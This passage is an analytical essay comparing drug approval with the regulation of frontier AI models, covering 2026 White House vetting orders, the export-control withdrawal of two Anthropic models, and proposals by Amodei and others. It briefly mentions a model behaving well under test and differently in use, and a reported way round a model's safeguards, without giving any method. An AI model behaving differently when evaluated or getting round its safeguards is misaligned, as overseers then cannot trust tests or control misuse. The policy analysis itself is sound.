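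The medical record supports him on this point. It took six months to show that the HIV drug ritonavir halved deaths among people with advanced AIDS. The number of patients a trial needs falls with the square of the drug's effect, so a lung drug twice as good as the one Insilico planned for could be tested in about 80 people instead of 320, and the company would recruit them much sooner. Those 80 would still need a year of treatment if the measure is the yearly decline in lung capacity. For a slow disease, a better drug reduces the size of the trial more than its length. Neither the vaccines nor ritonavir needed AI, so they are evidence of what very good drugs can do, and it is still a forecast that AI will find such drugs.

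Amodei's June 2026 essay also lists parts of testing that AI might replace. Software could predict whether a drug is poisonous, so that companies need fewer animal studies, or choose the dose, so that a trial like rentosertib's doesn't have to test three. These uses seem the most promising, because a later trial would reveal a mistake. Two of his other suggestions are riskier. One is the synthetic control arm, in which data from outside the trial replace some of the patients who would have received a placebo or the usual treatment. When Zepzelca was tested against a real comparison group, the patients on standard chemotherapy did better than similar patients had in the past, so a synthetic group based on the old results would have made the drug look more effective than it was.

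The other is to have AI develop new surrogate endpoints, particularly for ageing, where a trial that measured survival could take decades. Amodei wrote in 2024 that researchers need markers of ageing that stay reliable once people start designing drugs to improve them. The CD4 count proved unreliable in this way with zidovudine. Analysing more data can suggest a marker, but researchers still have to give people a drug that changes it and see whether they live longer.

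He says these methods "may soon" replace slow experiments and asks regulators to decide now what proof they would need to accept them. He offers no example of a trial that AI has already shortened.

Trials can be shortened without waiting for a better model. A reform that cut them from eight years to seven would bring every drug that had yet to enter trials forward by a year, which is twice the time that would be lost if the model in the first row of the table came out a year late. Amodei worries more that regulators will be too slow to approve medicines that AI helps to find than that they will miss a danger, but he wants compulsory testing of AI models and a government power to block their release. Someone who cares most about patients who will die waiting could consistently support both shorter trials and these controls on AI models.

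## The American attempts of 2026 to vet AI models like drugs

At the start of 2026, no federal law let US officials approve or refuse an AI model before release, and Congress had still not passed one by early December. In between, the White House considered a review that one official compared to the FDA's, adopted a weaker, voluntary version, and then used trade law to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models.

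| Date in 2026 | Step |
|---|---|
| April | Anthropic announces Claude Mythos Preview and gives it only to selected organisations |
| 6 May | Kevin Hassett, a White House official, compares the vetting of AI models to drug approval |
| 21 May | President Trump postpones an executive order on AI hours before he is due to sign it |
| 2 June | Trump signs a version with a voluntary review of up to 30 days |
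| 9 June | Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class as Mythos, to the public |
| 12 June | The Commerce Department applies export controls, and Anthropic withdraws Fable and Mythos |
| 1 July | The two models return |
| 30 November | Dario Amodei proposes a federal law with compulsory testing and a waiting period |

### Hassett's comparison and the voluntary order

Anthropic said that Mythos could find and exploit zero-day vulnerabilities, flaws that a program's makers do not yet know about, in every major operating system and web browser. A criminal could use such a model to break into a bank, unless the bank used it first to repair its systems. *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order*, a commentary from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that in the alarm that followed, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Jerome Powell, then chair of the Federal Reserve,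 called an urgent meeting with financial executives, and federal agencies scrambled to get the model.

Hassett, who directs the National Economic Council, said on Fox Business on 6 May that models that might create vulnerabilities should be released after they have been "proven safe, just like an FDA drug" (Bloomberg Law, *White House Prepares Order to Boost AI Security, Hassett Says*, 2026). The FDA, however, considers a drug safe enough if its benefits outweigh its dangers for a stated use. It widened the approval of Elevidys, for example, although about 40% of treated patients had shown signs of liver injury. Hassett did not name a use or a benefit for the models.

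The order that Trump was due to sign on 21 May was much milder than Hassett's remark had suggested. *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026), an article on the legal site Lawfare, describes a leaked draft. A company could ask whether its new model counted as a "covered frontier model" and then let officials and chosen "trusted partners" examine it for up to 90 days before release. The National Security Agency (NSA), an intelligence agency, would lead the classified tests that set the threshold for covered models. One clause ruled out any compulsory licence.

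Trump called off the ceremony about three hours beforehand, when some of the invited executives were already flying to Washington. He said he did not want to endanger America's lead over China. David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser until March, had phoned him that morning. According to *Trump Abandons 'FDA for AI' Proposal* (Görgen, 2026), Sacks worried that voluntary reviews would one day become compulsory, and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Elon Musk had also spoken to the president.

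The order that Trump signed on 2 June cut the 90 days to 30. CSIS places the 30 days before a company gives the model to other trusted partners, but an Associated Press report in Fortune, *Trump killed his own AI order* (2026), places them before public release. If CSIS is right, the public could wait much longer than a month. CSIS doubted that the order would change much, because the largest American developers had already agreed to let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a unit of the Commerce Department, test their models.

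CAISI had done 40 evaluations by May with about 30 staff, according to Federal News Network's *WH ‘studying’ AI security executive order*. Frazier and Rozenshtein wondered whether it could handle a queue, and cited a three-month period in which companies had released six models. At that rate, a 90-day review would have CAISI testing six models at once, with five staff on each if they all did nothing else. A 30-day review would have it testing two at once, with 15 staff on each. The shorter window would therefore reduce thoroughness less than it seems to, as long as the tests fit into a month.

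### Who got Mythos, and what widened its release

Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for sharing Mythos, was a staged release, in which a developer gives a model to a few selected users before offering it to everyone. Anthropic chose organisations that could use the model to secure their own software. OpenAI did something similar with GPT-5.5 Cyber, which CSIS describes as having abilities like those of Mythos.

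Expanded access also gives a few people a product that is not yet on general sale, but the patient bears most of the risk. If a Glasswing partner had let Mythos leak, the harm would have fallen on strangers. Strangers also benefited, since repairing a program makes everyone who uses it safer. The choice of partners affects outsiders too. Frazier and Rozenshtein, who supported the draft order, conceded that letting officials help choose partners would give the government a way to pick winners, and that companies left out might be less prepared for new attacks.

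According to CSIS, the account of Mythos's hacking abilities came from Anthropic itself. The government was also testing advanced models, but Görgen reports that much of this work was moving to intelligence agencies, which cannot publish their evaluations. Outside experts could not use those evaluations to check a developer's claims about its model.

A staged release gives defenders only limited time, because other developers catch up. Sacks told Fox Business in May that Chinese and other models would have advanced hacking abilities within six months. If the partners repaired a tenth of the remaining serious flaws each month, 90% would be left after 30 days, 73% after 90 days, and 53% after six months. A month is long enough for officials to learn what a model can do, but far too short for defenders to repair much of the world's software.

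Drug companies widen a drug's use after a larger trial, but Anthropic widened access to its model by relying on safeguards that sent some users' requests to a weaker one, as described in its announcement, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (June 2026). Anthropic has also said that it tested the model with government officials and received assurances that it was safe, according to Londoño (2026) in *The White House’s Approach to Frontier AI*, a Cato Institute article. Nobody had shown that the model's hacking abilities were less dangerous than people feared. The case for release therefore depended on the safeguards keeping ordinary users from those abilities, and it would fail if users found a way round them.

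Another private company told the government that it had found such a way. Three days after the release, the Commerce Department acted.

### Licensing through export controls

Export controls limit the transfer of sensitive technology to foreigners, including those living in the United States. Londoño recounts that Anthropic found it too complex to block only foreigners from using Fable and Mythos, so it shut both models down for everyone. It then negotiated privately with the White House. When Fable returned, its safeguards switched to weaker models more often. OpenAI also delayed the full release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

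Londoño calls the result "a licensing system in disguise" and thinks it worse than a formal one. Nobody outside the talks knows why the models were considered too dangerous to sell and later safe enough to sell again. The government based its justification on verbal evidence, and there was no report of an expert evaluation. Londoño opposes drug-style approval of AI, but concedes that the FDA's process ties decisions to specific risks and lets companies appeal. In October, Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) also described the arrangement as licensing in practice. In early November, the administration was still refusing to release information about its testing framework, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026).

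This criticism seems right. When Peter Marks overruled his staff on Elevidys, the FDA published his reasons and theirs, so outsiders could see that he had relied on a result in eight boys. Nobody can check the decision on Fable this way. Some of the evidence may have to stay secret, because publishing a way around the safeguards would help attackers, but officials could still publish the standard they applied and the kind of test they used.

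AI executives who had backed Trump's promises of deregulation also complained that the improvised crackdown was worse than anything President Biden had proposed, according to a Politico report relayed by Constantin (2026) in *Silicon Valley paid to kill AI regulation*. Frazier and Rozenshtein had warned on 26 May that a White House without an orderly process would overreach when a threat arrived. The government imposed the export controls 17 days later. Trump had by then signed the order Frazier and Rozenshtein wanted, but its voluntary process was not enough to prevent the controls.

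The episode did show that a government can take an AI model off the market much faster than a drug. The FDA needed 49 months to remove Makena after its trial failed, while Fable was withdrawn three days after its release and returned 19 days later. The quick withdrawal was possible because Anthropic runs the model on computers it controls. If a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, anyone can keep a copy, and no regulator can recall the model.

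### Why drug approval fits frontier AI poorly

*An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) defines approval regulation as a system in which a company must test its product and the regulator uses the results to decide whether the company may proceed. The regulator's power to refuse permission lets it insist on good tests and gives companies a reason to test carefully. Companies also want to keep the regulator's goodwill for later submissions, which is one reason they rarely bypassed the FDA under Right to Try.

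The system depends on conditions that medicine mostly meets. The regulator can identify the product, knows which companies make it, can see that they are testing it, and has methods for measuring its dangers. Carpenter and Ezell doubt that frontier AI meets enough of these conditions.

Every Tarvex pill contains the same molecule, so doctors can combine the results from thousands of patients. Developers and customers can change an AI model after its release by training it further or connecting it to other software, and either change can give it new abilities. A regulator would have to decide which changes make a new product and whether the old test results still apply. The version of Fable that returned in July, for example, used the same model behind stricter safeguards. A refused drug also does little harm on a shelf, but thieves can steal a refused model and use it. Carpenter and Ezell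 therefore ask whether approval would have to begin before a large training run, not just before release.

The harms are also difficult to measure. Reviewers of a new drug know to look for liver damage, and can estimate how often it occurs and what it does to patients. People can name some disasters that frontier AI might cause but cannot estimate their probabilities, and there may be others that nobody has imagined. Before the 2008 financial crisis, regulators ran stress tests on financial institutions but did not test for a large enough fall in house prices. A model may also learn in training to behave well under test and differently in use.

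This difficulty directly affects the approve-now rule, which depends on H, the loss if the drug does not work. A reviewer of Tarvex can estimate H at two months of life, but nobody can put a comparable figure on a frontier model, and any estimate depends heavily on what people assume. Medicine has also been wrong about H, most seriously with the heart-rhythm drugs in CAST, but researchers there could count the deaths among about 1,450 patients and stop. They cannot do this for a disaster that happens once and affects everybody. Carpenter and Ezell add that a terrible imagined outcome doesn't by itself justify the strictest possible rule.

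Finally, the risks can spread. A bad drug harms the people who take it, but an attack planned with an AI model can spread between computer networks, and an engineered germ can spread from person to person. A country that refuses to approve a dangerous model is still exposed if a developer releases one elsewhere, and strict rules in one country may push laboratories to another. Carpenter and Ezell conclude that common international rules matter far more for AI than for drugs.

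They also doubt that regulators could see enough of what developers do. Even the FDA struggles with this. Five years after the FDA approved their drugs in 2008, companies had completed 26 of the 85 follow-up studies they had committed to run. American agencies employ more than 60,000 bank examiners, while CAISI has a staff of about 30.

Carpenter and Ezell do not rule out approval. They expected the high cost of training to keep the number of developers small, and thought regulators could detect large training runs through the data centres that host them. The first expectation held in 2026, when officials easily identified the few companies they needed to deal with. The other obstacles remain. If smaller groups can soon train dangerous models cheaply, or alter published ones, there will be too many developers for officials to deal with in this way.

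### Reporting, evidence of benefit and duties after release

Carpenter and Ezell would begin with lighter rules and learn from them, as the United States did with drugs. In 1906 Congress gave the government power to inspect drugs and remove them from sale, but no power over most drugs before they were sold. Review before sale came in the 1930s, after a crisis, and companies did not have to prove effectiveness until 1962. For AI, the equivalent first steps are registering large models, reporting accidents and agreeing on common tests. Regulators could add a veto if the tests became good enough. California, New York and Illinois have taken similar first steps, with laws on transparency, companies' safety plans and incident reporting, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

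Carpenter and Ezell concede the main weakness of this plan, that the worst harms may be impossible to recover from. The early drug laws let regulators learn from poisonings that killed only some patients. A gradual approach therefore works well for frequent, small accidents but protects poorly against a first catastrophe.

*Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024), by the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, puts more weight on what the FDA makes companies find out. Before the agency existed, nobody knew much about how drugs worked, and companies had little reason to investigate. They started because they could not sell a drug without evidence. The institute thinks AI developers, who reveal little about their models, need a similar push, and that compulsory documentation would help even if regulators could not block a model.

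Its other main recommendation is to require evidence of benefit as well as safety. The approve-now rule depends on both, but the 2026 reviews covered only dangers, mostly in hacking, and did not require anyone to show what a model was good for. An official who knows only that a model is dangerous cannot judge whether to release it, and will tend to approve everything or block too much. Evidence of benefit is easiest to collect for a single application, such as reading scans, and the institute thinks FDA methods fit best there. For general-purpose models, it suggests borrowing from financial regulation, which deals with failures that spread through a whole system.

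The institute also warns that a regulator has the most power just before a product goes on sale, and much less afterwards. Makena supports this, as does FDORA, in which Congress let the FDA require a confirmatory trial to be under way before approval. Doctors and insurers provide a second check when they decline to use or pay for a weak drug, as Medicare did with Aduhelm. AI has few equivalents of this check. The voluntary order of June set up a review before release but no duty to keep studying a model once people were using it.

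Anthropic's proposal that month did include such duties. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* reports that developers would publish a risk report at least every six months, tell an agency about serious security incidents within 15 days and hire an independent evaluator. Someone other than the developers would rate and assign the evaluators, so that companies couldn't shop for a lenient one. OpenAI had published a proposal eight days earlier. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticizes it for giving far more detail on how federal law should override state law than on how to measure danger, and for leaving policymakers to build most of what the system needs.

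### The case against approving models at all

Critics of drug-style approval start with the harm caused by delay. Out of Control's *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe*, a newsletter essay written in reply to Hassett, points to beta-blockers, a class of heart and blood pressure drugs. The FDA approved the first of them, propranolol, in 1968, three years after Europeans could get it, and did not approve it for high blood pressure until 1978. The essay cites estimates of thousands of deaths a year from such delays. It argues that delaying an AI model does broader harm than delaying a single drug, because a model helps with diagnosis, drug discovery, translation and much else, so its delay sets back the whole economy.

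The beta-blocker example is fair, but the essay leaves out the heart-rhythm drugs that CAST found to be killing patients. Its point about general tools is stronger, though the loss from a delay depends on how long it lasts and what people can use in the meantime. If a model that doubles the speed of laboratory work comes out 30 days late, it delays a drug by about 15 days. Scientists can use the previous model while they wait, whereas a dying patient may have no treatment. Such delays also don't add up over successive releases, because developers can use a new model to build the next one before the public gets it. The critics would have a much better case if a review took a year, as they fear.

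Approval may also favour big companies, which can afford lawyers and survive a late launch, over start-ups and universities. But this doesn't fit well with what happened in May, since two of the men who reportedly phoned Trump before he dropped the order run very large companies. A rule that covers only the most capable models would also miss most small developers for now, but training costs are falling, so today's threshold will catch smaller firms later unless officials raise it. The essay adds that requiring a licence for software that produces text may violate the constitutional right to free speech. No court had to decide this in June because Anthropic negotiated.

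The critics accept some precautions. Out of Control supports voluntary testing and describes it as reasonable to give defenders early access to powerful new models, which is much of what the June order provided for. It therefore disagrees with Frazier and Rozenshtein mostly about whether a voluntary review will stay voluntary. The events of 12 June suggest that Sacks was right to worry about this.

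Sacks argues that the threat of product liability should discipline AI companies, with no approval system (Constantin, 2026, *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*). In September he told CBS News that fear of AI "is becoming a panic" (*It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*). Liability works reasonably well for harms that a court can trace to one company and that the company can pay for. It gives too little protection against a disaster that costs more than the company is worth, or one in which nobody can prove which model the attacker used. Drug companies face both lawsuits and FDA approval, and Carpenter and Ezell note that approval and liability exist side by side in many industries.

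### Amodei's proposal

Amodei had described the choice in September in terms that a drug regulator would recognise. Failing to build AI deprives people of its benefits, Amodei wrote, and building it too fast is reckless. On 30 November Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, set out five principles for a federal law:

- Companies would assess the risks each time they began training a new frontier model or using it internally, and would disclose serious incidents.
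- Government agencies, or outside organisations they license, would test the models.
- Independent evaluators would work inside the companies with roughly the access of an employee.
- A new model with much greater abilities could not help to improve later models for a waiting period, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first.
- An agency would block models that passed set levels of ability without matching improvements in safety.

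Under Amodei's proposal, the government could stop a training run as well as a release. Parekh (2026), in the newsletter commentary *AI*, calls this close to a licence to train and considers it the most far-reaching idea in the essay. The power to stop training answers the objection that a model can do harm before anyone sells it. Amodei also wants a defined procedure for such decisions, to prevent arbitrary or secret ones. Such a procedure was the main thing missing when the government acted against his own company in June.

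The waiting period has no real counterpart in drug approval. It limits only the use of the model to build better models, and customers can use it for other things if it has passed its tests. A laboratory looking for a cancer drug could therefore use the new model during the wait, and patients would lose only because later models were delayed. Lifland, the forecaster who wants a pause, estimates that if every improvement from January 2027 had to wait 60 to 90 days, AI that can do all the work of AI research would arrive about two months later, and AI that can do nearly all office work would arrive 3.5 to 5 months later. These are the middle values of very wide ranges. At the doubled laboratory speed used above, a five-month delay in a model's arrival would delay a drug by two and a half months.

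Anthropic has adopted a shorter wait of 14 days. Reuters, in The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026), took the gap between 14 days and 60 as a sign of the commercial pressure on the company, which had just sold shares to the public. Anthropic also postponed the first stage of training its next model from November to January. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, quotes Amodei calling six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Lifland estimates that the postponement delays dangerous abilities by only two or three days, because research continues in the meantime, while a 14-day wait applied to every model would delay them by two to four weeks. Anthropic has also paused the general release of new frontier models until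 it gets better at detecting misuse.

### The replies

Sacks called the plan regulatory capture, meaning rules that serve the companies they are supposed to restrain, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits* (2026). Anthropic could gain from rules that its smaller rivals find harder to meet. But a company seeking protection usually wants one weak federal law that overrides stricter state laws, and Amodei wants the opposite. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes his view that federal law should be a floor that states can exceed, and that companies that obey it should still be liable for harm they cause through carelessness. The waiting period would also burden the leading company most.

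*Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026), a report in the conservative magazine National Review, describes "a chilly reception outside Anthropic" for the proposals. Some of the criticism came from people who want stricter rules. Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, agrees with Amodei about state law and liability, but thinks Amodei asserts, without arguing for it, that careful companies can make the risks very small. Lifland supports the risk assessments, the testing and the evaluators, and wants a longer wait. He doubts the United States can slow down for long enough without an agreement with China.

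Their sharpest disagreement is over the fifth principle. Lifland would cap the computing power companies may use for AI research. Amodei considered such a cap in September, but now prefers limits that depend on a model's abilities and safeguards, because they reward companies for making models safer. Such limits are closer to how the FDA works, but they have the weakness that Carpenter and Ezell identified, since the agency must be able to tell whether a model is safe enough. A cap on computing needs no such test, because inspectors can measure how much computing a company uses, but it would slow safe and dangerous research alike. The choice between them depends on how good the safety tests are, and Lifland himself says that disputed judgments are unavoidable in the present state of the science.

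OpenAI published its own proposal on the same day as Amodei's. The company's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, want shared limits on how far AI may exceed human ability. Developers would raise those limits only after proving that their safeguards work. Parekh points out that Altman and Brockman specify no government role, waiting period or means of enforcement.

Congress may take up the question in 2027. Democrats won both houses in the November elections, and Parekh reports that Democratic senators are preparing a broad AI bill. The bill would need Trump's signature or enough votes to override his veto.
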